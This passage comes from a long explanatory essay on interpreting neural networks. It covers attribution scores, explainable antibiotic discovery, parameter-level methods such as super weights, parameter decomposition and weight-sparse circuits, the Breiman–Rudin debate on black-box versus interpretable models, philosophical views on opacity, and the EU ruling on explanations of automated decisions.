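That could have meant the attribution method was at fault. To find out, McCloskey and colleagues used the scores to design altered molecules that should fool the network if it had learned the wrong rule. The network misclassified them, so the scores had revealed a fault in the network that the test accuracy had not shown.

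A network can learn the wrong rule and still predict correctly when chemical groups tend to occur together. Suppose a molecule binds only if it contains both group A and group B, but every molecule in the dataset with A also has B. A network that detects only A will make no mistakes in training or on test molecules from the same source. It will fail only on molecules that have A but not B.

McCloskey and colleagues turned this into a test that chemists can run before trusting scores from real data. A chemist who suspects a binding mechanism labels the molecules in the dataset according to that mechanism, trains a network on the labels, and checks whether attribution recovers the mechanism. If it doesn't, the chemist can't rely on scores from that kind of network and dataset to reveal the mechanism, even if it is the real one. The chemist can fix this by simplifying the network or adding molecules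 that separate the groups. Passing the test doesn't show that the suspected mechanism is the real one, because the chemist supplied the labels.

### A new class of antibiotics

In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, Wong, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested 39,312 compounds in the laboratory to see which stopped the growth of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and which were toxic to human cells. They trained networks on the results, then used the networks to make predictions for about 12 million other compounds.

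For compounds that looked effective and safe, the researchers searched for a "rationale", a part of the molecule that the network would predict to be active by itself. The search removes atoms and bonds piece by piece to find smaller fragments that still have high predicted activity. A rationale is therefore more like a learned mask than a list of scores.

The researchers used the rationales to group promising compounds by shared fragment, which lets chemists make and compare variations on one structure. They tested 283 compounds, and the active ones were concentrated in these groups. One group worked against MRSA and other bacteria that resist common antibiotics, and it reduced infections in mice.

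Much of this success was due to the predictions. Stokes and colleagues found the antibiotic candidate halicin in 2020 using a similar network without such explanations (*A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery*). The rationales added a way to move from individual molecules to a structural class. They didn't show how the compounds kill bacteria, which the researchers had to investigate in the laboratory.

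Wong and colleagues could not have known in advance that their networks had avoided the kind of mistake McCloskey and colleagues found. The networks might have predicted high activity for a fragment only because it often occurred alongside the part of the molecule that was active. The laboratory tests of new compounds containing the fragment could have exposed such an error.

### Checks that the successes share

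In each successful case, researchers used the network's explanation to form an idea, then tested the idea in a way that could have proved it wrong:

| Case | Idea | Test outside the original network |
|---|---|---|
| Knots | Three measurements are enough to predict the signature | A new network, specially built knots and a proof |
| Permutations | Swaps of the first or last object have a special role | A proof of the resulting formula |
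| Interferon | SPI motifs control the response | Removing the motifs and inserting them elsewhere, in living cells |
| Antibiotics | Compounds that share a fragment kill bacteria | Growth tests, then infected mice |

They also confirmed that the network predicted well before asking what it relied on. This check is necessary, because we can learn little about a domain from an inaccurate network, but McCloskey and colleagues' perfectly accurate networks show that it isn't enough.

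The ideas were also specific. The first conjecture about knots covered every hyperbolic knot, so a single counterexample was enough to refute it, whereas a vague claim such as "the geometry matters" would have been hard to refute. The mathematicians found counterexamples by building unusual knots for the purpose, after millions of ordinary knots had produced none. Researchers in genomics and chemistry can do something equivalent by designing sequences and molecules that separate features that normally occur together.

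Other recommended checks were less common. Davies and colleagues retrained their networks ten times to test the scores, but Krumwiede and colleagues used Enformer without retraining it. None of the four relied on agreement between several attribution methods. Such checks are most valuable when testing outside the network is slow or expensive, because they can rule out bad ideas before anyone spends months on them in the laboratory.

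These cases are well known because they worked, so they don't show how often attribution leads to a discovery. To estimate that, researchers would have to report every idea from the scores that they tested, including those that failed, as Zhou and colleagues recommend for laboratory work.

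## What attribution can say about individual parameters

Someone who wants to repair a network, or remove something it has learned, may need to know what particular weights do. Implementation-invariant scores can't show this, because they are the same for every set of parameters that computes the same function. In the running example, a positive score for x1 doesn't show the sign of x1's first-layer weights, which are −1 in network A and 1 in network B.

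### Different weights, same function

Reordering the hidden units in a layer does not change the output if each unit keeps its own weights. A layer of 300 units has 300 factorial orderings, or about 10^614. The network that Davies and colleagues trained on knots had three such layers, so it had about 10^1843 equivalent arrangements. Asking what the 17th unit does therefore makes sense only for a particular trained network. A retrained network might have a similar unit in any position, or it might not have one.

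ReLU networks also allow rescaling. For any positive number c, ReLU(c·z) = c·ReLU(z), so someone can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by c, divide its outgoing weights by c, and leave the output unchanged. With c = 10, network A becomes:

- f(x1, x2) = 1 − 0.1·ReLU(10 − 10·x1 − 10·x2)

The weight from x1 is now −10 instead of −1, but the network behaves exactly as before. The size of a single weight is therefore not a reliable measure of its importance.

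If the architecture is small and known, the function can still narrow down the weights. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) gives the example ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2), whose slope jumps along the lines x1 = 0 and x2 = 0. A network with two hidden units and no biases must use one unit for each input to produce those jumps, so only the order and scale of the units remain free. But finding the jumps requires slopes at many inputs, and a saliency map gives them at only one. In the running example, the jump at x1 + x2 = 1 shows that some hidden unit gives the inputs equal weight, but not whether the weights are positive or negative.

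### Reading importance from the weights

The old formulas from ecology start from the weights instead of the function. Write w_hi for the weight from input i to hidden unit h, and v_h for the weight from that unit to the output. In their simplest forms, the scores for input i are:

- Garson: Σ_h |v_h|·|w_hi|, divided by the total for all inputs
- Olden: Σ_h v_h·w_hi

Reordering the units doesn't change either sum. Neither does rescaling them, because multiplying w_hi by 10 and dividing v_h by 10 leaves their product the same.

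Some versions of Garson's algorithm lack this protection. They first convert each hidden unit's incoming weights to shares, then multiply those shares by the unit's outgoing weight. For ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2), this gives each input 50%. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 changes neither the function nor the shares, but x1 drops to 9% because the outgoing weight is smaller.

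A different weakness of Garson's simplest form is that it ignores cancellation. Suppose we add two hidden units to network A that compute 5·ReLU(x2) and −5·ReLU(x2). Together they contribute nothing to the output, but they raise x2's share from 50% to 92%. Olden's formula keeps the signs, so the extra units cancel and the scores stay the same.

Olden's scores were 1 for each input in network A and 0 for each input in network B. They differ because, for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, Olden's formula gives the slope that the output would have if every hidden unit were on. Network A's unit is on when x1 + x2 is below 1, where the slope is 1. Network B's units are both on only when x1 + x2 is above 1, where the slope is 0. The formula therefore describes one region of the input space, and it doesn't show whether real inputs fall there.

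Olden's formula is a reasonable summary of a nearly linear network. This may help explain why it did so well in Olden, Joy and Death's simulations. For other networks, averaging gradients over real inputs is safer, since the gradient at each input depends on which units that input turns on.

### What input gradients show about a whole layer

Averaged gradients can also say something about the weights after all, though not about single ones. The starting point is a table called the average gradient outer product. For every pair of features, it multiplies their two slopes at each of n inputs and averages the results:

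- G_ij = (1/n) · Σ (∂f/∂x_i · ∂f/∂x_j)

As *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) explains, a diagonal entry is the average squared slope for one feature, and the other entries measure how similar the slopes for two features are. The corresponding table for the weights is the layer's weight matrix multiplied by its transpose:

- (WᵀW)_ij = Σ_h w_hi·w_hj

*Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2022) proposes that training makes these two tables proportional. For a deeper layer, it uses the gradient with respect to that layer's input instead of the network's. *Science* published a version of the paper in 2024.

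They tested this on networks that classified photographs of faces. For four tasks, such as detecting a smile or a necktie, the correlation between the two tables for the first layer was at least 0.97. They also trained networks with five hidden layers of 1,024 units on 121 sets of tabular data, and the median correlation was above 0.85. In these tests, they started the first layer near zero and subtracted the starting weights before comparing, so the results reflect what training added to the weights.

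In another test, a network detected lipstick with 91% accuracy, but both tables highlighted the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with one person's lowered accuracy by only 4 percentage points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27. These edits confirmed the fault that both the weights and the gradients had indicated, that the network relied on the eyes more than the lips.

The match is surprising because rescaling a hidden unit changes WᵀW but not G. The match can't hold for every set of weights that computes the same function, so it must depend on which set training produces. A chain of L layers with one weight each, and no activation functions, shows how this can happen. Weight decay, a common addition to training, penalises the sum of the squared weights. If two weights must multiply to 4, then 2 and 2 have a sum of squares of 8, while 1 and 4 have 17, so weight decay pushes the weights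 towards being equal. If all L weights equal w, the slope is w^L and G, its square, is w^(2L). WᵀW for the first layer is w², which is G raised to the power 1/L.

Tansley and colleagues proved this relationship for linear networks of any depth, under certain assumptions about training. The weight table is therefore proportional to a power of G that depends on the number of layers, not to G itself. In one of their experiments with five linear layers, the similarity between the tables rose from 0.915 before training to 1.000 after. A similarity of 0.9 is therefore weaker evidence of the relationship than it may seem.

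For non-linear networks, the match can fail. When the inputs to ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) are spread evenly over positive and negative values, both slopes are 1 in a quarter of cases, so the off-diagonal entries of G are 0.25. Those of WᵀW are 0, and no power of G has zeros in those positions. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) describes the similarity in practice as usually high but below 1, and dependent on the starting weights, architecture, data and training procedure.

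Even a perfect match would not identify individual weights. In a layer of 1,024 units, each entry of WᵀW is a sum of 1,024 products, and many different sets of weights have the same sums. A perfect match can also fail to reveal the weights' signs. With inputs spread evenly over the square from 0 to 1, every entry of G is 0.5 for both small networks. Every entry of WᵀW is 1 for network A and 2 for network B, so both networks match G perfectly even though their weights have opposite signs. The tables can show which combinations of inputs a layer amplifies, but not how much each unit contributes.

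### Scores for the parameters themselves

The gradient of an output with respect to a weight measures how much the output changes when the weight changes slightly. In network A at (0.3, 0.2), raising the weight from x1 by 0.01 raises the hidden unit by 0.003 and lowers the output by the same amount, so the gradient is −0.3. Rescaling the hidden unit by 10 changes the gradient to −0.03, although the network still computes the same function.

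Multiplying the gradient by the weight removes this dependence on scale. The product is (−1)·(−0.3) = 0.3 before rescaling and (−10)·(−0.03) = 0.3 after it. It estimates how much the output would fall if the weight were zero. Here the estimate is exact, since deleting the weight lowers the output from 0.5 to 0.2.

Weight times gradient is closely related to gradient times input. If we add up weight times gradient over all the weights leaving an input, we get that input's slope multiplied by its value. So the parameter scores split each input score among the connections that carry it, which lets them distinguish networks that input scores can't. At (1, 0.5), gradient times input is zero for both inputs in both networks, but the connections from x1 score differently:

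| Connection from x1 | Weight times gradient | Fall in output when the weight is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Network A, to the only hidden unit | 0 | 0.5 |
| Network B, to the first hidden unit | 1 | 1 |
| Network B, to the second hidden unit | −1 | −0.5 |

The scores correctly show that network B's connections pull in opposite directions, but they have the same problem with saturation as input gradients. Network A's hidden unit is off, so the gradient is zero, even though deleting the connection would switch the unit back on. Setting the weight to zero and running the network again avoids this problem, and rescaling doesn't affect that test either. But it takes one run per weight, which is too many for a network with billions of weights.

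A common compromise is to use gradients to choose candidates and deletion to test them. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that did this with Pythia-1B, a small language model. The system ranked attention heads by Fisher information, which is computed from squared gradients, to find those that help the model report what another person believes. Deleting the top-ranked head lowered accuracy on questions about such beliefs from 86% to 34%, with almost no effect on predictions for ordinary text. The deletion is stronger evidence than the ranking, because squared gradients depend on how the weights are scaled. But an attention head is a large block of weights, so this result doesn't show what any single weight does.

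### Super weights

Deleting one weight usually has a tiny effect on a large network, but *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reported individual parameters whose removal makes a language model worse by orders of magnitude. According to *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026), this doesn't happen in every model.

The same paper tests whether super weights are also good places to change a model. In the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of the open model OLMo, training only the super weights (between 100 and 8,192 parameters) reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same layers improved the models. LoRA, a standard method that makes simple changes across whole weight matrices, also worked while training only 0.16% as many parameters as the model has.

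So a network can depend heavily on a weight that is a bad target for editing. Similarly, removing a fuse stops a whole machine, but a repairer learns little from that about how the machine works and can't improve it by adjusting the fuse.

### Splitting the parameters into parts

Individual weights are hard to interpret partly because of superposition, in which a network can represent more features than it has units by spreading each feature over many units. A weight may then take part in several unrelated calculations, each of which may use thousands of weights.

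Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore look for parts larger than single weights (*Interpretability in Parameter Space*, 2025). Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, splits the network's parameters into components, each with one value for every parameter in the network. It trains the components so that they add up to the original parameters, only a few are active on any input, and each is as simple as possible. To decide which are active, it scores every component with gradients, much as weight times gradient scores a single weight. It then keeps the k highest-scoring components and trains them to reproduce the network's output.

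They tested the method on three toy networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. One network computes 100 simple functions with only 50 hidden units, so each function has to share units with others. The method found components that roughly matched the individual functions.

However, each component takes as much memory as the whole network, and the results depend on choosing k well. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) adds that gradient scores are often poor estimates of a component's real effect. It replaces the components with smaller pieces. Each piece belongs to one weight matrix, responds to a single pattern in the layer's input and adds a single pattern to the layer's output.

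For each input, the method predicts an importance g between 0 and 1 for every piece. During training, it multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1, then penalises any resulting change in the network's output. It also penalises high values of g. A piece can therefore have an importance near 0 only if weakening it, by any amount, has little effect on the output.

In a toy network that compresses 40 features into 10 hidden values, the components pointed in the same directions as the true weights, and their lengths were accurate to within about 1%. The earlier method's components were about 10% too short.

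The two methods decomposed the output weights of the network with 50 hidden units differently. Attribution-based decomposition split them into about 100 components, one per function. The stochastic method found 50 pieces that act together, in effect as a single component. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey blame a poor choice of k for the earlier, attribution-based result. They are probably right, but they had not been sure what to expect from those weights, so even this toy network was not a test with a fully known answer.

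*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extends the stochastic method to more realistic networks, namely small transformers. It also describes a related approach, L3D, which looks for parts that can reconstruct the network's per-example gradients instead of its weights.

### A whole language model in pieces

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposed every weight in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, except those that convert tokens to vectors and back. The decomposition allowed for 38,912 pieces, but the model needed only 9,972 of them in total, and about 205 for a typical token.

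The main change in the new method is a harsher test of the pieces. Removing both of the earlier units, which compute 5·ReLU(x2) and −5·ReLU(x2), has no effect, so a test that removes all the supposedly unimportant pieces at once would count both as unimportant. But removing only one changes the output a great deal. The new method therefore searches for the combination of weakened pieces that changes the output most, and trains the decomposition so that even this combination changes it little.

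The next table shows how well the model predicts text with different pieces in use. Lower loss is better. The last column gives the share of the original model's training needed to reach the same loss.

| Pieces in use | Loss | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Less important pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
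| Only pieces with an importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The result in the last row is less bad than it looks, because a model gains most of its ability early in training and later improvements are small. But the 205 or so pieces per token clearly don't account for everything the model does.

The decomposition also fails under a determined search for combinations of pieces that the method classifies as unimportant but that can wreck the output. The KL divergence between the model's predictions and the original ones was 0.8 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition needn't withstand every possible attack. That may be true, but a divergence of 25 makes it hard to treat those pieces as irrelevant.

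Other results are more encouraging. Varying the method's capacity from half to four times the original hardly changed the number of pieces in use, which suggests that this number depends more on the model than on the settings. Many pieces also have recognisable roles. One in the second layer responds to the word "it", and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but".

Bushnaq and colleagues also found a pair of pieces that directs attention to recent tokens. Both are spread over several attention heads, so studying one head at a time would reveal only part of the mechanism. Deleting one of the pair greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while deleting most other pieces of its kind had little effect. The researchers also edited the model's parameters by hand and changed how it predicts emotions, though they present this as a proof of concept.

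### Networks trained with few connections

It may be easier to train a network with readable weights than to interpret an ordinary one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

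They then took 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, and searched for the smallest part of the model that could do each one. At the same accuracy, the parts found in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those found in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tested single weights by deleting them one at a time and recording where the predictions changed most. Another language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight matters, such as when the current word is "import" or "from".

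The test for each rule restored the deleted weight only where the rule applied. A rule passed if this recovered at least 75% of the lost accuracy, if restoring the weight everywhere else recovered no more than 25%, and if the rule applied to at most half of the text. The table shows the share of non-zero weights with a rule that passed on text not used to write the rules.

| Model | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably across ten samples |
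|---|---|---|
| Sparse, from Gao and colleagues | 35% | 15% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 17% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on the same stories | 9% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5% | 0.4% |

The two models trained on stories give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and data. The exact percentages are less reliable, since using a different language model to write the rules changed them by up to 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stayed the same. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

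Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. They had trouble keeping the sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they don't expect such models ever to match the strongest dense ones. As an alternative, they trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with connections that translate between their internal values. Changing the value that represents the type of quotation mark in the sparse model changed which mark the dense model predicted.

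### Why circuit analysis is a different task

A circuit is a set of units and connections inside a network that together produce some behaviour. Researchers use input attribution to find which parts of the input mattered, and circuit analysis to find how the network got from the input to the output. In the running example, input attribution divides the output between x1 and x2, while circuit analysis would show that networks A and B level off by different mechanisms.

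The difference is clearer in the model that closes strings. An attribution map would probably highlight the opening quotation mark, as most people could guess. The circuit, which has 9 connections, shows how the model uses that mark. One unit detects a quotation mark of either type, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first unit's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's signal to the end of the string.

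Understanding a circuit can also help predict how a model will behave on new inputs. Gao and colleagues found that one model tracks nested lists by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. If so, a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close the list with too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. A map showing that the brackets mattered would not have suggested this weakness.

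A circuit that is easy to read may not be the one the network uses. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main results on sparse models and presented evidence that the circuits don't match the models' real computations. The worry is reasonable because researchers look for the smallest set of parts that can do a task while everything else is fixed at its average value, and the intact network may do the task differently. Gao and colleagues found that removing the circuits badly damaged performance. This shows that the parts are necessary, but not that they work together as the circuit depicts.

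Large weights can be misleading here too. An article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a site for research on the internals of language models, describes "interference weights". Components of a transformer communicate through a limited number of shared channels, so the weights can connect two components strongly even if they never interact on real data. Someone who read the weights without running the network would infer a mechanism that doesn't exist. Garson's formula has the same flaw, because it counts a path whether or not any signal travels along it.

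Finding circuits may not always require a specially trained model. Many researchers first use a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that rewrites a model's internal values as a longer list of mostly zeros. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that the ordinary units between attention layers provide an equally sparse starting point. They trace circuits directly through those units, so their method works on existing dense models without a second network.

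## Choosing to explain, replace or only test a network

Attribution and circuit analysis are attempts to explain a network after training. Someone deciding whether to rely on a network could instead replace it with an interpretable model, which is simple enough to read directly, or treat it as a black box and judge it only by its test performance. The choice depends mostly on what the user needs to know and how accurate a simple model would be, and many users should combine the options.

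### Judging a network by its performance

The statistician Leo Breiman, who developed random forests, made the best-known case for putting accuracy first. A random forest is a large set of decision trees, each grown with some randomness, that vote on the answer. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), he gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand why the model works.

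Breiman argued that a model that predicts badly is a poor guide to whatever produced the data, however easy it is to read. One of his examples used 19 measurements from 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Predicting that everyone survives is wrong 20.6% of the time. Logistic regression, a linear model for probabilities, was wrong 17.4% of the time, and a forest 12.3%. The logistic regression gave the most weight to measurements 7 and 11, but with only those two its error rose to 22.9%, worse than assuming that everyone survives. The forest relied most on measurements 12 and 17, and with either one alone it had an error of 14.3%.

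In this example, Breiman looks for the reasons behind a model's predictions with a simple form of attribution (shuffling one measurement at a time), although people sometimes cite him for the view that nobody should ask a model for reasons. The example also gives some support to replacing the forest with a model that anyone can read. Once the forest had been used to identify measurement 12, a logistic regression on that measurement alone did nearly as well. It was wrong 15.7% of the time, about five more patients than the forest.

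In *Against Interpretability*, the philosopher Maya Krishnan (2020) argues that "interpretable" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want interpretability as a means to other aims, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. Making interpretability the goal hides other ways to achieve those aims. For example, a bank can check for discrimination by comparing its model's refusals and errors for men and women, without explaining any prediction. According to a summary by Pedeferri (2021), Krishnan adds that an account of what happens inside a network isn't a justification, just as people don't justify their answers by describing how their neurons fire. Krishnan doesn't claim to have made a decisive case for giving up the concept.

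The main weakness of relying on tests is that they cover only the conditions tested. If a network makes no serious mistake on 3,000 randomly chosen cases, we can be 95% confident that its rate of serious mistakes is below 0.1%, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. But this holds only if future cases come from the same source. The COVID-19 networks that relied partly on text markers in X-rays would have passed such a test easily. A better test, on images from other hospitals, did expose them. This suggests that explanations are most useful when nobody can run the better test, or when the network has failed it and nobody knows why.

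### Replacing the network

Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that a post-hoc explanation can't match the original model perfectly, because if it did, nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

An explanation can predict a model's output well and still rely on different features from the model. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a secret risk score that US courts have used in bail and parole decisions. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on factors correlated with race, such as age and criminal history.

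This argument works well against methods that imitate the network with a second model, as LIME does, but it doesn't show that every attribution score is false. In the running example at (1, 0.5), occlusion correctly gives x2 a score of 0, because setting x2 to zero leaves the output unchanged. The score leaves out almost everything else about the network. Post-hoc explanations are incomplete by construction, but they can still be faithful.

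Attribution maps still leave out important information about what a network does. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", that look almost the same. They show which parts of the photograph the network used but not how it used them. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that complete and linear scores can't be relied on to show how the output would respond to a change in a feature.

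An interpretable model avoids these problems because the user reads the model itself. One of Rudin's examples comes from CORELS, a program that learned from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if any of these is true:

- the person is a man aged 18 to 20;
- the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences;
- the person has more than three prior offences.

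Rudin reports that these rules have true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses over 130 factors. Fewer inputs also mean fewer clerical errors. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

CORELS chooses the list of rules that minimises:

- (share of training cases misclassified) + λ · (number of rules)

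With λ = 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if doing so lowers the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best rule list is hard in general, but it took CORELS less than a minute on the Florida data.

The comparison with COMPAS shows that a simple public model can replace a secret one, but not that it can replace a deep network. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if its owner published it.

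### How accurate simple models are

Breiman compared single trees with forests on ten datasets. These are six of the results:

| Data | Error, single tree | Error, forest |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Glass | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Satellite | 14.8% | 8.6% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |
| Letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |

Wright and colleagues still say that single trees often predict rather poorly. But Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, objects that Breiman's trees came from CART, a 1984 algorithm that chooses one split at a time and never checks whether the whole tree is the best available. Newer programs can find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes. Rudin also counts generalised additive models as simple. These add up a separate curve for each feature, so the predicted risk of reoffending can fall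 with age and then level off, which a linear model can't represent.

Rudin expects simple models to do well when the outcome depends partly on chance. Many different models are then about equally accurate, which Breiman called the Rashomon effect. If there are enough good models, and simple functions can closely approximate complicated ones, some of the good models should be simple. This argument is much weaker when the input determines the answer, as with a photograph that either contains a chair or doesn't. Rudin accepts that complex neural networks dominate work on images and language.

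Breiman's results fit this account fairly well. On the diabetes and glass datasets, where even the forest was wrong more than 20% of the time, the single tree made 1.05 and 1.4 times as many errors as the forest. On digits and letters, it made 2.8 and 3.6 times as many. However, the tree also made twice as many errors on breast cancer, which is an ordinary table of medical data.

Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit-scoring models at Fair Isaac, replied to Breiman in 2001 that a scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data. Breiman called this an exception, while Rudin considers it the norm and cites similar results on newer credit data. Rudin's team worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York and found that complex methods did no better than logistic regression. The engineers could read the simple model and spot faults in the data,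 and correcting those faults improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

These examples don't show how often a simple model will match a black box on a new table of data. But anyone with the data can check by training both kinds of model and comparing them on the same test set. Rudin suggests that regulators require organisations that introduce a black box to report this comparison. That seems a reasonable minimum, since it lets everyone else see whether the black box performs better, and by how much.

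Images and text are different. A single pixel means almost nothing, so a short list of rules about pixels would be useless. Rudin argues that designers can still build in some interpretability, for example with networks that work by comparing a new case with earlier ones. These are less interpretable than a rule list, since a network still determines which cases are similar. For language, Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models are easier to understand than ordinary ones but need far more computation. Medical images are harder to place in Rudin's scheme because the input is pixels, as in a photograph of a chair, but the outcome may be uncertain, such as whether a patient's condition will get worse.

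### Misreading a simple model

Haufe and colleagues reply that people also misread interpretable models, such as their two-weight model with a suppressor variable. They say generalised additive models can mislead in the same way, and that people who recommend such models rarely state what readers may conclude from them. They accept, however, that a sparse model leaves fewer features to investigate.

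This problem is worse when several simple models predict well. Breiman notes that 30 variables give about 140,000 possible sets of five, and many of those sets usually predict almost equally well. Each set leads to a different conclusion about which variables matter. Rudin can find an accurate simple model because there are many of them, but for the same reason we may learn little about the world from the one she finds.

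Rudin can reply that a rule list shows exactly what the model will do, which is what someone needs to check or dispute a decision. Rudin mostly agrees with Haufe and colleagues about causes. She notes that past crimes predict future crimes without causing them, and recommends studying causes with methods that don't depend on interpreting a single model.

### What the explanation is for

Part of the dispute comes from the word "interpretability". Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, finds that people want it for different and sometimes conflicting reasons. Some need a transparent model, and others need a post-hoc explanation. Lipton also questions the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks aren't. A linear model with 10,000 weights is no easier to understand than many networks.

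Haufe and colleagues give an example with three users. A regulator wants to know whether sex or race unduly affects a hiring model. A doctor wants to know whether a diagnostic model relies on features with no biological relevance. A developer wants to know which inputs the model uses, so they can drop the rest. No current method answers all three questions. Haufe and colleagues therefore recommend first stating what the user needs to know as a formal problem, then choosing a method and testing it on data with a known answer.

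This is also the best defence of post-hoc explanation. Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* describes how the opacity of deep networks has forced the field to put readability ahead of completeness, which critics see as a failing. Incompleteness matters less when the question is narrow. For example, a developer can use attribution to pick inputs that look unnecessary, then retrain the model without them and measure the loss in accuracy. The scores don't need to reveal a mechanism or a cause, and retraining will show whether the choice was bad. The same scores would be a poor basis for advising a patient. For a question about one or two features, running the network on altered inputs is still better.

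### Opacity and scientific understanding

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that opacity isn't the main obstacle to learning from a network. The paper starts with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of counters sit on a board, and any counter with fewer than 30% of its own kind among its neighbours moves. The board ends up segregated. The rules are easy to understand, but they explain segregation in real cities only if there is evidence that people move for this reason. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty".

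Sullivan then compares three networks that are equally opaque:

- One identifies melanoma from pictures of skin. Doctors already know a lot about how the appearance of a mole relates to cancer, so the network can add to their understanding.
- Deep Patient predicts diseases from medical records. It did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for that at routine check-ups. This suggests that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions and not only disease.
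- The third guesses sexual orientation from dating photographs. Shown one gay and one straight man, with five pictures of each, it told them apart 91% of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also responded to grooming and to how people pose.

The comparison is persuasive about the third network, whose accuracy did little to support the theory. But the melanoma case needs two links, one between the appearance of moles and cancer, and one between the network and the appearance of moles. Medical knowledge supplies only the first. If doctors tend to photograph suspicious moles next to a ruler, for example, the network might have learned to detect rulers. Sullivan accepts that researchers need a general idea of what a network responds to, and suggests saliency maps as one way to get it. So opacity does matter, because it makes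 the second link harder to establish. Sullivan (2022) adds in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* that when errors are more serious, researchers need both stronger outside evidence and more transparency.

Duede (2022) argues instead, in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, that opacity matters when scientists treat the network's output as a finding that needs justification, but not when they use it only to decide what to investigate. The theorem about knots is a good example of the second case, because it rests on a proof and would be true even if the attribution scores had been a lucky accident. Opacity can still cause problems at the discovery stage, since a misleading hint can waste months of laboratory work. The distinction also depends on researchers doing the independent test, which they did in few of the genomics papers in the 2026 audit.

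### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over decisions a computer makes about them without human involvement, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under the SCHUFA ruling, a credit score counts as such a decision when a company "draws strongly" on it.

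The main ruling on explanations is case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The information she later received suggested that her credit was very good. On 27 February 2025, the Court ruled that:

- she could require an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data;
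- the explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a list of every step is enough;
- the complexity of the calculation doesn't remove the duty to explain it;
- a company that claims trade secrets must show the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

The Court added that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

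The ruling doesn't ban neural networks or require interpretable models. But the words "actually applied" give Rudin's criticism some legal weight, since a second model that imitates the first using different features would probably not qualify. Shapley values also fit the Court's suggestion poorly, because they don't show how a different income would have changed the model's output, which can be found by running the model again with that income.

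The 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act, quoted by Haufe and colleagues, would require designers of high-risk systems to enable the organisations using them, such as hospitals or banks, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The GDPR right, by contrast, belongs to the patient or customer.

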